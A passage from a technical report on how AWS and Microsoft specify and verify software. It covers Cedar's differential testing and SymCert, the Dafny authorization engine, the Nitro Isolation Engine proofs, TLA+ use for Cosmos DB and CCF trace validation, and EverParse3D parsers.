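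The string-length bug involved a function in an early, unreleased version of Cedar. The model and the Rust code gave different results because "length" has several meanings. For example, a computer can store the letter "é" as a plain e followed by an accent mark. That is three bytes in the common encoding UTF-8, two code points (the numbered characters of the Unicode standard) and one character on the screen. If a policy allowed names of length two or less, an engine that counted bytes would deny a request with the name "é" stored this way, while one that counted code points would allow it.

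A test had found that the two programs disagreed about length, but neither was necessarily wrong, because nobody had decided what length should mean in Cedar. The team had to decide what the language should offer. They eventually agreed that the function would confuse users more than it helped them, and removed it.

In a third case, the specification itself was wrong. Cedar policies can refer to network addresses, for example to allow access only from a company's own network. An IPv6 address has eight groups of digits, and a double colon can replace a run of all-zero groups, so 2001:db8:0:0:0:0:0:1 can be written as 2001:db8::1. When all eight groups are zero, the address can be written as just "::". The model rejected this valid address, while the Rust code correctly accepted it.

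None of the listed theorems specifies what text counts as a valid address, so the mistake did not contradict any of them. If the engineers had assumed that the model was always right, they would have changed correct production code to match it. ShardStore's reference models had contained errors too, but Cedar's model was wrong even though it came with thousands of lines of checked proof.

The Rust code was not clearly at fault in other cases either. The published list of ten differences between the two programs labels two as errors in the Rust code, one as an error in the model, and the other seven only as disagreements. The programs sometimes used different names for the same function, and the Rust code accepted an older way of writing numbers in addresses that the model rejected. In one case the team traced the problem to an outside Rust package for reading addresses and later wrote its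 own replacement. When the programs disagree, engineers have to investigate or make a decision, because the disagreement alone does not show which program to correct.

Three of the nine missed bugs needed inputs that the generators could have produced but did not. Another three needed malformed policies or schemas of a kind the generators never produced, and the last three were in parts of the product that the tests never called. The most worrying bug is probably the incorrect `in` operation, because Cedar uses it to decide whether a user belongs to a group.

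Testing found 21 bugs, all but four of them before Cedar became open source. In November 2024, Torlak's slides *Cedar* (2024) listed totals of six bugs from failed proof attempts and 26 from differential testing.

### Checking customers' policies with SymCert

Even a correct engine will enforce a policy that is wrong. An application's developers write their own policies, and a customer may want to know whether two sets of policies always give the same decisions, or whether a new rule blocks everybody. Testing cannot cover every possible request, so AWS translates policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver. A mistake in the translation could make the tool report that two policies are equivalent when they are not. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a framework in Lean for building such tools and proving them correct.

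In her example, an online school allows all users to take introductory computer science courses, and the tool must determine whether this policy denies every request. The solver finds a counterexample in which Alice asks to take a course called "Lean 101", whose level is "100". The solver's raw answer also places the category "All" inside itself, which is impossible in Cedar's data. SymCert repairs such details before it shows the counterexample to a person.

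The central proof is about the compiler, which turns a policy's condition into a formula. Let e be the condition, S a situation with some values unknown, and I a choice of values for the unknowns. Compiling the condition and then filling in the values must give the same result as evaluating the condition in the completed situation:

fill(compile(e, S), I) = evaluate(e, fill(S, I))

Torlak first tried to prove this directly in Dafny. That produced about 8,000 lines for only part of the language, and the proof was fragile and of no use for the other components. In Lean she split it into two simpler statements:

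1. fill(compile(e, S), I) = compile(e, fill(S, I)). It makes no difference whether one fills in the values after compiling or before.
2. compile(e, C) = evaluate(e, C) for any situation C without unknowns.

Substituting fill(S, I) for C in the second statement gives the original claim. Suppose the condition is `resource.level == "100"` and the level is an unknown x. The compiler produces the formula x = "100", and filling in "200" for x makes it false. Filling in "200" before compiling gives "200" = "100", which is also false, and Cedar gets the same result when it evaluates the condition. Once the two statements are proved, the final proof takes four lines.

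### 158 hours of modelling and 505 of proof

Torlak kept detailed time logs, which are rare in this field. They give the following person-hours:

| Part of SymCert | Model | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, with supporting definitions | 81 | 327 |
| Authorizer | 1 | 11 |
| Constraints on group membership, and repair of counterexamples | 29 | 167 |
| Interface to the solver | 47 | 0 |
| Total | 158 | 505 |

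Torlak states the ratio of proof to modelling time as 5:1, but the whole project took 505 hours of proof and 158 of modelling, or 3.2:1. The 5:1 figure seems to leave out the 47 hours spent modelling the interface to the solver, which SymCert trusts without proof. Without those hours, modelling took 111 hours and the ratio is 4.5:1, which rounds to 5:1.

The 663 hours are about 83 eight-hour days. Most of the 158 hours did not go into deciding what SymCert should do. Its models are working programs, and the proofs show that they agree with Cedar's evaluator and authorizer, which the team had already specified. A few theorem statements define what SymCert had to achieve. The logs are therefore good evidence of how long it takes to write a program and prove it correct against an existing specification, but much weaker evidence of how long it takes to write the specification. They also record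 an expert's work, so they aren't enough on their own to project how long other teams would take.

Once SymCert existed, Torlak used it to build five analyses for an AWS service in one working day. They check whether a set of policies denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one set allows everything another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request. The 39 lines of models took less than an hour to write, and the 512 lines of proofs took seven hours. The service's developers used the Lean programs for a prototype, then rewrote them in Rust for production. They still test the Rust version against the Lean version every day.

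The prototype found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published. Some policies were redundant or had no effect because others already covered their cases. So even the language's developers can write policies that don't do quite what they intended.

### Agreeing on dates took longer than the proofs

Cedar's developers later added three substantial features to the language. Each first had to go into the Lean specification of Cedar and then into SymCert:

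| Feature | Cedar specification: lines added | Days | SymCert: lines added | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types with a fixed list of members | 107 | 3 | 22 | a few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 950 | 26 | 2,537 | 8 |
| Labels attached to users and resources | 367 | 1 | 1,261 | 4 |

Cedar's support for dates started as a written proposal for two new types and 15 functions. Formalizing it took 26 days, partly because the proposal was ambiguous and the developers had to refine it before they could say exactly what the functions do. They also had to update the models and proofs of the evaluator and the validator. A developer new to Lean then extended SymCert in eight days, although this took more than twice as many lines as the formalization.

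Torlak estimated some of these times from the dates of code changes, and the people involved differed in skill, so the comparison is rough. The newcomer also had the advantage of a settled definition of every function and many existing proofs to imitate. Those who formalized Cedar's dates had to work out what the proposal meant while they wrote it down.

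## Specialist teams: Amazon's authorization engine and the Nitro Isolation Engine

Cedar's designers settled a disagreement about the length of a string by removing the function that computed it. AWS could not remove features from its main authorization engine, because customers had been writing policies for it for about a decade. The engine decides more than a billion times a second whether to allow a request to one of over 200 AWS services, and a change in a small detail could lock a customer out or let an intruder in. By 2019 AWS had decided that tests, code reviews and attacks by outside security testers no longer gave enough assurance for the engine to change as fast as it needed to. A large team that included many verification specialists spent four years building a replacement in Dafny, along with a proof. The replacement had to make the same decisions as the original. The team describes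 the work in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*.

Specialists also wrote the specification for the Nitro Isolation Engine, a new program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. They had no existing behaviour to copy, but they had to describe the processor and define what it means for one customer's data to stay secret.

### Recovering a specification from Java code

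The authorization engine takes a list of policies and a request. Like Cedar, it allows the request if some policy permits it and none forbids it. AWS's public documentation states this rule, but many details, such as how the engine compares dates or matches text, depended on the Java code. There was no published standard, so the running program's behavior defined what was correct, even where its programmers had intended something else.

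The team wrote a specification based on the Java code and AWS's public and internal documentation. They wanted it to be executable so that they could compare it with the old engine long before they had proved anything. In early 2020 Dafny could not yet produce Java, so they wrote a temporary version in Scala, which works with Java. The Scala version took about two months to write and came to 1,100 lines.

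The specialists ran the old engine's own tests on the Scala version, then compared the two programs on random inputs. As with Cedar, purely random policies and requests would rarely have matched, so the specialists wrote generators by hand that made matches more common. After about three person-months, the tests covered 83 percent of the instructions and 72 percent of the branches. They had exposed 13 differences, and the team corrected the specification each time.

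The team then moved the specification to Dafny and made it more precise. For example, a policy can apply to every file whose name matches `photo-*.jpg`, where `*` stands for any text, including none, and `?` stands for exactly one character. The Scala version left this matching to a library. The Dafny version defines it, in roughly this way:

```dafny
predicate Matches(p: string, t: string) {
  if p == "" then t == ""
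  else if p[0] == '*' then
    Matches(p[1..], t) || (t != "" && Matches(p, t[1..]))
  else
    t != "" && (p[0] == '?' || p[0] == t[0])
            && Matches(p[1..], t[1..])
}
```

Here `p` is the pattern, `t` is the text, and `p[1..]` is the pattern without its first character. If the pattern starts with a star, the star either matches nothing more or matches one character of the text and stays in the pattern.

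The team proved 52 statements about the specification, including that a policy forbidding a request always overrides policies that allow it, and that two stars in a row match the same texts as one. Such proofs can show that the specification behaves as a reader of the documentation would expect, but not that the old engine behaves the same way. For example, a matcher that ignored the difference between capital and lowercase letters would also treat two stars like one.

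### Faster code with a proof

The definition of `Matches` is easy to read but can take exponential time to run, because it has two possibilities to try for each star at every character. The production version uses a faster algorithm whose running time grows at most with the square of the input's size. This version takes 220 lines of Dafny, half of them hints for the verifier. The essential line of its contract requires the result to equal `Matches(p, t)` for every pattern and text. The team wrote nearly every function in the engine twice in this way, once for readability and once for speed, and proved that the two versions agree.

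| Part of the new engine | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs in Dafny | 11,570 |
| Descriptions of Java's libraries in Dafny | 1,557 |
| Implementation in Dafny | 2,751 |
| Java generated from the implementation | 3,303 |

The first row combines the specification and the proofs. The 1,100 lines of Scala suggest that the specification is a small part of the total, though the Scala version was less detailed. The second row contains assumptions about the environment, because Dafny accepts these descriptions of Java's lists and strings without proof.

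Dafny had a compiler to Java by then, but the Java it produced was slow and hard to read. The team wrote another compiler, for a restricted part of Dafny, that produces Java resembling handwritten code. The engineers who operated the old engine could therefore review the new one without learning Dafny, and *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* credits that review with building the trust needed for a launch. Nobody proved the compiler correct, but the team tested it on random programs, which exposed several bugs, and used a separate tool to check the Java it produced.

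The proofs also needed maintenance. At one stage most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, sometimes an unrelated one, and delayed deployment by up to 14 days. The specialists rewrote the worst proofs so that they relied less on automatic search. In the part of the engine that handles text, this lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100. Across the project, the number of statements whose proofs were likely to break fell from 41 to 4.

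### Seven mismatches in live traffic

Throughout 2023, AWS ran the new engine on copies of real requests, but only the old engine's decisions took effect. The team compared the two engines' decisions on 0.1 percent of requests at first and raised the share to 100 percent as disagreements became rarer.

| Comparison with the old engine | Differences |
|---|---|
| Early specification, on random inputs | 13 |
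| Eight successive versions of the new engine, on live requests | 7 |
| The last of those versions alone, on 10¹⁵ live requests | 0 |
| Old engine as the shadow, for a month after the launch | 0 |

At a billion requests a second, 10¹⁵ requests amount to about twelve days of traffic.

One mismatch came from a deliberate simplification. The specialists had left milliseconds out of dates and times, reasoning that a policy change can take seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. But the old engine compared milliseconds. If a policy allowed access until exactly 12:00:00 and a request carried the time 12:00:00.400, the old engine would treat the request as too late, while an engine that dropped the milliseconds would allow it. The simplification was reasonable and could have become the rule in a new language like Cedar, but here it was an error because live requests showed that the difference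 could change a decision.

Other mismatches involved rare cases of wildcard matching and the way the engines represented Unicode text. Java stores text in 16-bit units, and most emoji take two. A `?` matches one of these emoji only if it stands for a whole character rather than a single unit.

All seven mismatches were faults in the specification. The team found no errors in the proofs or the tools at this stage, so the new engine had made wrong decisions because it followed the specification, which only the comparison with real behaviour could reveal.

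About a third of the project's effort went to specification, proofs and implementation, a third to the compiler, and a third to testing and validation. The specialists were still correcting the specification in the final months of testing, so some specification work falls outside the first category. The paper gives the project's length, four years, but not its effort in person-years. Its 38 authors include Rustan Leino, who created Dafny, and Emina Torlak and Michael Hicks, who worked on Cedar. Eight of the 38 have since left Amazon for universities or other companies.

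AWS launched the new engine in early 2024. It took 65 percent less time per decision on average. Part of the gain probably came from rewriting code that had grown for a decade. But the proofs let the team keep optimizing during the shadow tests, and no optimization changed a decision. The specification also helps AWS add features, because the team can prove that a new version of the specification preserves the old decisions before anyone changes the production code.

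AWS has a second formal description of how it authorizes requests, presented in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (2025). Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues built it to analyse how different types of policy interact, because earlier work had mostly described policies one at a time.

### A small program that keeps virtual machines apart

A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a separate computer. A cloud provider runs many customers' virtual machines on one server and uses software called a hypervisor to divide the server among them. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor has done this since 2017, but it also contains device drivers and business logic, and its developers did not design it for verification.

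AWS therefore moved the critical part into the Nitro Isolation Engine, a new program written in Rust, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory. It has to send the engine a request, known as a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting.

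The engine isolates virtual machines mainly through translation tables. Each virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, and the processor looks up the real location of each address in a table. If the tables of two virtual machines mistakenly pointed to the same location, one customer could read or overwrite the other's data.

### Specifying the processor and the calls

The effect of changing a translation table depends on how the processor reads it, so the specialists needed a formal description of the Graviton5 architecture. They also needed a formal description of Rust. They defined μRust, a subset of the language that leaves out advanced features such as traits, and gave each construct in the subset a meaning in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The Rust programmers had to use only this subset.

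Each hypercall has a contract. Amazon Science shows one for the call that switches on a virtual processor, in the odd case where a virtual processor tries to switch itself on. Its formula is long, but in words it amounts to this:

```
before:  the call has passed all the earlier error checks
         the caller and the processor to switch on are the same
after:   the call returns the error code AlreadyOn
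         nothing else in the system has changed
```

The last line would be tedious to write out for every part of a server's memory. The specialists used separation logic, which Bart Jacobs also used for linked lists in the Rust contest. In this logic, A ∗ B means that memory splits into two parts that do not overlap, one satisfying A and the other B. If a function f turns any state satisfying A into one satisfying B, then for any statement R about memory outside A:

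{A} f {B} implies {A ∗ R} f {B ∗ R}

An author describes only the memory that a function uses, and all other memory stays unchanged. The contracts also require every call to finish without causing a runtime error or an invalid memory access.

### Specifying secrecy

Proving that code meets such a contract does not show that data stays secret. If a contract said that a call returns a byte of another customer's memory, code that did so would satisfy the contract. The specialists therefore wrote a more abstract specification, in which each hypercall is a single step, and proved that it agrees with the detailed contracts. They stated confidentiality separately.

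The definition starts from an observer who can see only part of the system. Write s ≈ t if this observer cannot tell the states s and t apart. Confidentiality then requires that for every step:

s ≈ t implies step(s) ≈ step(t)

Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines, each with one public and one private register. Suppose a program sets the public register to 1 whenever the private one contains 1:

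| Machine | Private register | Public register before | Public register after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell A from B before the step but can afterwards, and so learns what the private registers contained. This counts as a leak under the definition, even though the program never copied the private value directly.

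Integrity is easier to state. An operation on one virtual machine must not change the private state of another.

A useful virtual machine has to reveal some things, so the confidentiality theorem allows certain flows of information out of it. People had to decide what the observer can see and which flows to allow. The theorem would be weak if the observer saw too little or the permitted flows let too much information out. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan 2025) mentions the permitted flows but does not list them. The team's 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a conference on programming languages, describes confidentiality relative to "a definition of an observer". Anyone judging Amazon's guarantee would need to read these definitions before the proofs.

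### What 330,000 lines cover

Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in December 2025. By June 2026, when AWS made the first Graviton5 servers generally available, there were about 330,000. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, the specifications of the processor, the hypercalls and the security properties took up "much of" the earlier quarter of a million lines. That is far more than the few hundred lines of a TLA+ model, and few people outside the team could read all of it, though an ordinary laptop checked the earlier version in half an hour.

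The count does not measure how much of the engine the proofs cover. Mulligan's announcement described correct behaviour "for all operations". The abstract of a talk by Chong, Dockins and colleagues at a 2026 theorem-proving conference uses the same phrase, but lists only the main calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and some memory-fault handling as covered. The proofs did not yet cover PCI device management, which includes network cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to a virtual machine. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, also says that only the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine are verified, and that AWS will extend the proofs.

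The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS's HOL Light proofs of cryptographic routines avoid the compiler assumption because they apply to machine code, but those routines are much smaller. The specialists checked some of their descriptions by generating runnable code from the specification for conformance checking. AWS also runs conventional tests and Kani on the engine.

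AWS's specialists most often compare the Nitro engine with seL4, an operating system kernel whose machine-checked proof was also about a quarter of a million lines when its developers first announced it. Those developers have seen no bugs in the verified parts since. The Nitro engine, which has been in general use only since June 2026, has no similar record yet. The announcements and talk abstracts also do not give the project's duration, the total effort or the number of bugs that the work exposed, so the engine does not help to establish how much time and effort such a specification takes or how many defects it finds. Saidi says that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

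### Verus and the engine's locks

A Graviton5 chip has 192 cores, and two of them may need the same data in the isolation engine at once. The engine uses locks to prevent the kind of interference that made the shared counter lose an update. With one type of lock, the ticket lock, each core takes the next number and waits for its turn, like a customer in a shop. Mulligan reported that the team had used Verus and Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs, to verify the engine's locks and the barriers at which cores wait for one another.

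Verus is a verifier for Rust. A programmer writes the contract in the source file, in a notation close to Rust itself:

```rust
fn next_ticket(last: u64) -> (t: u64)
    requires last < u64::MAX,
    ensures t == last + 1,
{
    last + 1
}
```

Verus proves that the result is correct and that the addition cannot overflow. But this contract describes one core working alone, so a proof about the whole lock needs additional rules about who may change the shared value and when.

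*Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, August 2026) describes Amazon's use of Verus on key components of the isolation engine. Verus can respond in under a second, and AI agents help with the proofs. A Rust programmer would find its contracts more familiar than Isabelle's, but Parno is a verification researcher who also worked on the Isabelle proofs. The use of Verus is therefore not evidence that service engineers had started to write the engine's specifications.

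### Why specialists wrote both specifications

The eleven named speakers for the theorem-proving talk include some of the most experienced people in the field. Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle. Nathan Chong was the first author of the account of AWS's contracts for C. According to the biographies in Chong and Dockins's *Nitro Isolation Engine*, he holds a doctorate in verification techniques for graphics processors. Robert Dockins wrote a doctoral thesis on the foundations of a toolkit for verifying software, then spent eight years at Galois.

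Their training mattered because both teams had to do more than write properties in an existing tool. The authorization team had to build a compiler and learn to keep thousands of lines of proof stable. The Nitro team had to define a version of Rust, describe a processor and write its own proof automation, which it later released as a library called AutoCorrode. According to Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, the team proved each module separately and then combined the results, so the contracts had to be compatible. A proof about production code has to include all these details, most of which a TLA+ author can leave out when only looking for a flaw in a design.

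The service engineers' contribution is easier to see in the authorization project. Their old engine was the main source of the specification, their tests were the first check on it, and they reviewed the resulting Java. This review could catch a wrong decision in the code, but the paper does not report that they also read the Dafny specification. For the Nitro engine, the published accounts do not separate the programmers from the verifiers. Mulligan writes that its developers had verification in mind "from the first line of code", and keeping the program small and within μRust made the proofs feasible. AWS could impose such limits on a new component, whereas the authorization team found the old Java code too hard to verify and had to rewrite the whole engine.

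## Microsoft: database guarantees, a consensus protocol and message formats

AWS gave its most demanding specifications to teams of specialists. In three cases that Microsoft has published, specialists and product engineers divided the work differently. An intern and a database engineer specified what clients of the database Cosmos DB can observe. The developers of the Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for secure cloud applications, learned TLA+ and gradually took over checking their code against a specification. For EverParse, researchers designed a C-like notation that lets Windows developers describe message formats without writing proofs.

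### Two days of TLA+

People at Microsoft used TLA+ only sporadically from about 2004. Lamport quotes Chuck Thacker, who modelled the Xbox 360's memory protocol with an intern. They found a bug that would have made the chips lock up after about four hours of use. IBM, which supplied the chips, at first called the bug impossible, but later agreed that it was real and that IBM's tests would have missed it.

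Use grew from around 2015, mainly in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Some engineers taught themselves. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) is by an engineer on Azure's DNS service who learned the language from Lamport's book during a company hackathon week. The engineer then specified a system for coordinating snapshots and found that a proposed optimization introduced a bug that took 12 steps to appear. Cheng Huang, an engineering manager, told Lamport about a team that specified one of its data structures just for practice. The team trusted the code after careful review and days of stress tests, but the model checker found a safety violation.

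Markus Kuppe, who has led the development of the model checker TLC for more than a decade, teaches a two-day class for Microsoft engineers with little or no experience of formal methods. He describes it in a chapter of *Formal Methods Teaching* (Dubois and San Pietro, 2023). The students specify a known algorithm, because designing a new one would involve too many unknowns. The algorithm detects when a ring of computers has finished a shared job. Kuppe starts with an informal description that has a gap. Each computer passes on a token when it has no work left, and the leader concludes that the job is done when the token returns. Suppose A finishes and passes the token to B. B then sends A more work, finishes and passes the token on. The token reaches the leader while A is busy again. Kuppe points out the gap and adds a tally of messages to the token. The students then write the specification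 and check safety and liveness.

Kuppe asks students to watch a video and read a paper beforehand, but some don't find the time. During group exercises he makes deliberate mistakes for them to catch. He writes that survey results suggest the class successfully promotes formal methods at Microsoft, though this is his own assessment. Lamport attributes engineers' difficulty to "more a fear of math than the math itself" in Microsoft's *TLA+ Foundation aims to bring math-based software modeling to the mainstream*. After his seminars at AWS, Demirbas found abstraction the hardest thing to teach, and a two-day class on a ready-made algorithm gives students little practice at it.

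### What a client of Cosmos DB can observe

Cosmos DB keeps copies of customers' data in several regions. Customers choose among five consistency levels, which differ in how recent the data returned by a read must be. The database's developers already had TLA+ specifications, some by Demirbas, who had spent a sabbatical with the team, but these specifications did not cover data loss or the weaker kinds of read.

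*Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2022) specifies only the behavior that a client can see. According to the slides for Hackett and Kuppe (2023), *Turning an incident report into a design issue with TLA+*, Finn Hackett was a doctoral student on a summer internship, Kuppe was Hackett's mentor, and Joshua Rowe, a principal engineer on Cosmos DB, supplied the product knowledge. Hackett and Kuppe drafted a model from the public documentation, then repeatedly asked Rowe what was wrong with it and revised it until Rowe had no more corrections. The work took two person-months and produced 390 lines, including comments.

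The model represents the whole database as a single log of writes with two markers. Every copy of the database has the writes up to the first marker. A majority of copies worldwide have the writes up to the second, so those writes survive failures. A later write may still disappear, and a counter goes up whenever this happens. Suppose a customer has written A, B and C to the same key. Every copy has A, a majority has B, and only a few have C. The model then allows these answers:

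| Kind of read | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Strong | B |
| Bounded staleness | B or C |
| Session, with the token from writing C | C |
| Session, without a token | A, B or C |
| Consistent prefix | A, B or C |
| Eventual | A, B or C |

A session token marks a position in the log, and a client that presents one never gets an older value than the token allows.

An earlier draft treated each write as one indivisible step. Rowe explained that clients using the weaker levels can see a strongly consistent write before it is complete, as with C in the table. Splitting the write into two steps and checking everything again took two to three days. Other behaviours of the model also looked like mistakes at first but turned out to be real. For example, a client may read a value after the database has reported that the write failed.

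### Two documentation problems and a 28-day outage

According to Cosmos DB's documentation, a client using the consistent prefix level could never see write A and then write C, or B, then A, then C. The model allowed both. The first happens whenever a client reads after A and does not read again until after C. The second can happen with five copies of the data if A reaches copies 1, 2 and 3 and B reaches copies 1, 4 and 5. A client that reads from copy 5 and then from copy 2 sees B before A. For single reads and writes, consistent prefix therefore guarantees no more than eventual consistency, the weakest level. Microsoft's documentation team rewrote the passage.

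The other problem concerned 13 statements about how guarantees vary between regions. Twelve listed one or the other of these two equivalent levels. The last equated bounded staleness with strong consistency for clients in the region that accepts writes, which is wrong if that region fails and another takes over. Hackett and colleagues considered whether Microsoft could delete all 13. Microsoft confirmed their reasoning for single reads and writes but kept the statements because the two levels differ for transactions. The specification does not cover transactions, so the finding was partly a result of that omission.

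An outage in another Azure service had prompted the project. One server stored the details of a task in Cosmos DB and put a message in a queue. A second server picked up the message but sometimes could not find the details. Most requests still succeeded, and 26 days passed before a customer discovered the fault, according to *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* (2023). The outage lasted 28 days and affected thousands of subscriptions.

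Microsoft's internal report attributed the outage to a routing change that had altered the delay between the two servers' regions. The model revealed an older mistake. Both servers used session consistency but did not share a token, so the second was not guaranteed to see what the first had just written. The routing change only made the failure frequent enough to notice. When Hackett and colleagues passed the token along in the model, TLC no longer found the error, and the internal report's author agreed that the explanation made sense. Microsoft ended the outage by reverting a feature, but Hackett and Kuppe's slides describe a full repair as "a costly multi-year redesign".

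The people who wrote the specification did not check it against the database's code. They thought the code was too large and complex for a comparison with execution logs, so they relied on the documentation, the older specifications and Rowe's expert review. They had no equivalent of the live requests that exposed seven mistakes in AWS's authorization specification.

### Matching log lines to a model

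The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs applications on servers whose operators the customer doesn't have to trust. Azure Confidential Ledger, a tamper-proof record of data, is built on CCF. CCF's servers agree on a sequence of transactions through a protocol that began as Raft, but its developers have changed it so much that Raft's proof no longer covers it. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team specified the protocol in TLA+, starting from an existing specification of Raft. The team trained at a recurring two-day workshop.

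At first nothing connected the specification to the 63,000 lines of C++. Different people worked on each and understood the protocol differently. The team corrected errors that existed only in the specification, and the code contained bugs that checking the specification could not reveal. In spring 2023 the team began trace validation, a kind of conformance checking in which every line of a program's log must match a step the specification allows. AWS's PObserve, by contrast, checks logs only against a system's properties.

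A simplified log might look like this, where `matched` is the leader's record of how many log entries a follower shares with it:

```
1  leader    sends entries            matched = 5
2  follower  refuses them
3  leader    receives the refusal     matched = 3
```

TLC reads the lines in order and looks for steps of the model that fit them. The log passes if the model allows at least one behaviour that fits it. Here line 3 fails because a refusal left `matched` unchanged in the model, whereas the code could lower it. An engineer must then work out whether the code, the model or the logging is wrong.

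The log and the model rarely match line by line. For example, the log doesn't record lost messages, so the team let TLC drop messages before any step. The code also handled some messages in one step where the model used two, so they let TLC combine those steps. MongoDB had trouble with such mismatches when it tried trace checking earlier. Kuppe and his colleagues also changed the order in which TLC searches, so that it stops as soon as it finds one matching behaviour. For one specification, this cut the time to check a log from about an hour to less than a second.

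The logs come only from tests, because production builds leave out the extra logging. A mistake that appears only under customers' workloads can therefore go undetected.

### Six bugs in the consensus protocol

After the mismatch over `matched`, the team changed one line of the model to agree with the code. A random search of the model then found a sequence of 34 states in which the leader wrongly treated data as committed. An engineer turned it into a 150-line test, which confirmed the bug in the C++ code. Howard and colleagues list six serious bugs:

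| Bug | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| Elections counted votes from the old and new groups of servers together | Exhaustive model checking, 48 hours on a 128-core machine |
| A leader could commit entries from an earlier leader too soon | Comparing the code with the specification |
| A leader could commit data after a refusal | Trace validation, then random search |
| A follower could delete committed entries | Investigating logs that failed validation |
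| A follower could acknowledge more entries than it had just received | Investigating the previous bug |
| A retiring server could stop too early, leaving the others stuck | Random search, after the team made the model more realistic |

The first bug could produce two leaders at once. Suppose operators replace servers A, B and C with C, D and E. During the change, a new leader should need a majority of each group, but the code instead required a majority of all five servers. Server D could win with votes from C, D and E, although only C belongs to the old group. Meanwhile A, which hasn't yet received the change, could win with its own vote and B's, a majority of the old three. The bug did no harm because the operators had always added or removed one server at a time. With such small changes, a majority of the old group and a majority of the combined group always share a server.

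The second bug was that the programmers had left out a check that Raft's published description requires. They wrote a fix that passed every test, and merged it. Months later, they had to describe that part of the code more accurately in the model for trace validation, and a random search showed that the fix was unsafe. Howard and colleagues attribute the lack of a production incident to chance.

They also wrote a separate specification of what CCF's clients can observe. TLC took four seconds to find a 12-step case in which a read-only transaction misses an already committed write. Like the anomalies in Cosmos DB, this was real behaviour that few users would expect. The team kept it because most applications don't need the stronger guarantee, and hopes the specification will help explain it to developers.

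### From two months to one week

Adding the log statements and adapting the test software took about a day. Getting most of the consensus logs to match the model took about two engineer-months over four months. Most of that effort went into extending TLC, finding ways to handle differences between the model and the code, and working out which of the two was wrong, often with CCF's developers. Writing the roughly 400 lines of TLA+ that read the logs was a minor part.

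Trace validation for the client specification took about one engineer-week, and CCF's own experts did it with little help from the formal methods expert. This is good evidence that a product team can take over a technique that a specialist has introduced. However, the second task was easier, because the client specification has 375 lines and two variables, against 1,134 and 13 for the consensus specification, and TLC already had the necessary features. All five authors also worked in Azure Research, so CCF's developers may not be typical service engineers. The effort figures cover only trace validation, not writing the two specifications.

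The consensus specification is more than half as long as the 2,174 lines of C++ it describes, while ShardStore's reference models are about 1 percent as long as its production code. CCF's specification has to account for each logged step, so it could leave out much less. In return, the team got a specification it trusted as the authority on how the protocol works, and used it to add a feature in which a retiring leader nominates its successor. The checks now run automatically as the code changes, using a time-limited random search because exhaustive model checking was too slow.

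### A format description that becomes a parser

Operating systems receive network messages as strings of bytes and must check their form before using them. Programmers usually write this checking code, called a parser, by hand in C. A single missing check can let an attacker read or overwrite memory. In 2019 developers added a missing check to Linux code that had been in use for about 20 years.

Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, present EverParse3D, a tool that generates the parser from a description of the format. The notation, called 3D, looks like C's type definitions with conditions added. A message that consists of a length and some data could look like this:

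```
typedef struct _Message (UINT32 total) {
  UINT32 length { total >= 4 && length <= total - 4 };
  UINT8  data[:byte-size length];
} Message;
```

Here `total` is the number of bytes received. The length field takes up four of them, so the data can occupy at most `total - 4`. If the author forgot the condition `total >= 4`, the tool would reject the description. Without it, if only three bytes were received, the subtraction would wrap around to a number above four billion, and almost any length would pass.

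A developer uses the tool in three steps:

1. The developer writes the description, working from a published standard or from existing code.
2. EverParse3D translates it into F★, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and generates a C function that returns true only for bytes that fit the description.
3. The developer replaces the handwritten checks with a call to that function.

Writing a format description requires no proof, because the researchers proved one theorem that covers every valid description. Each description is interpreted both as a mathematical function and as a program that becomes C code. The function takes a string of bytes and either fails or returns a value and the number of bytes used. Two different encodings can never give the same value, which rules out a class of attacks based on ambiguity. The theorem guarantees that the program accepts and rejects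 the same inputs as the function and stays within its memory. A description can also include small actions, such as copying a field, which may add checks of their own. The proof covers the memory safety of these actions but not whether they behave as intended.

The proof also rules out an attack on shared memory. Suppose a virtual machine places a message in memory it shares with the host computer. The host reads a length of 10 and approves it, but the virtual machine changes the length to 10,000 before the host reads it again to copy the data. EverParse3D's code never reads the same byte twice, so the host can only use the value it checked.

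### Who described Windows' network messages

Microsoft first used the tool for the Virtual Switch, the part of Windows that carries network traffic between virtual machines and the outside world. The descriptions cover nearly 100 messages in four protocols. Swamy and colleagues also described several public internet protocols:

| Format | Lines of 3D | Lines of generated C, without headers | Tool's running time |
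|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Switch, all four protocols | 5,026 | 22,393 | 82 seconds |
| TCP | 279 | 1,689 | 11 seconds |
| UDP | 27 | 150 | 5 seconds |

The running times don't measure how long people took to write the descriptions, and the paper doesn't report that or identify who wrote which description. Its authors include both researchers and Windows developers, and Ramananandro's slides, *EverParse*, list nine contributors from Microsoft Research and nine from product groups. The two groups therefore produced the descriptions together, but it's unclear how much the Windows developers could have done alone.

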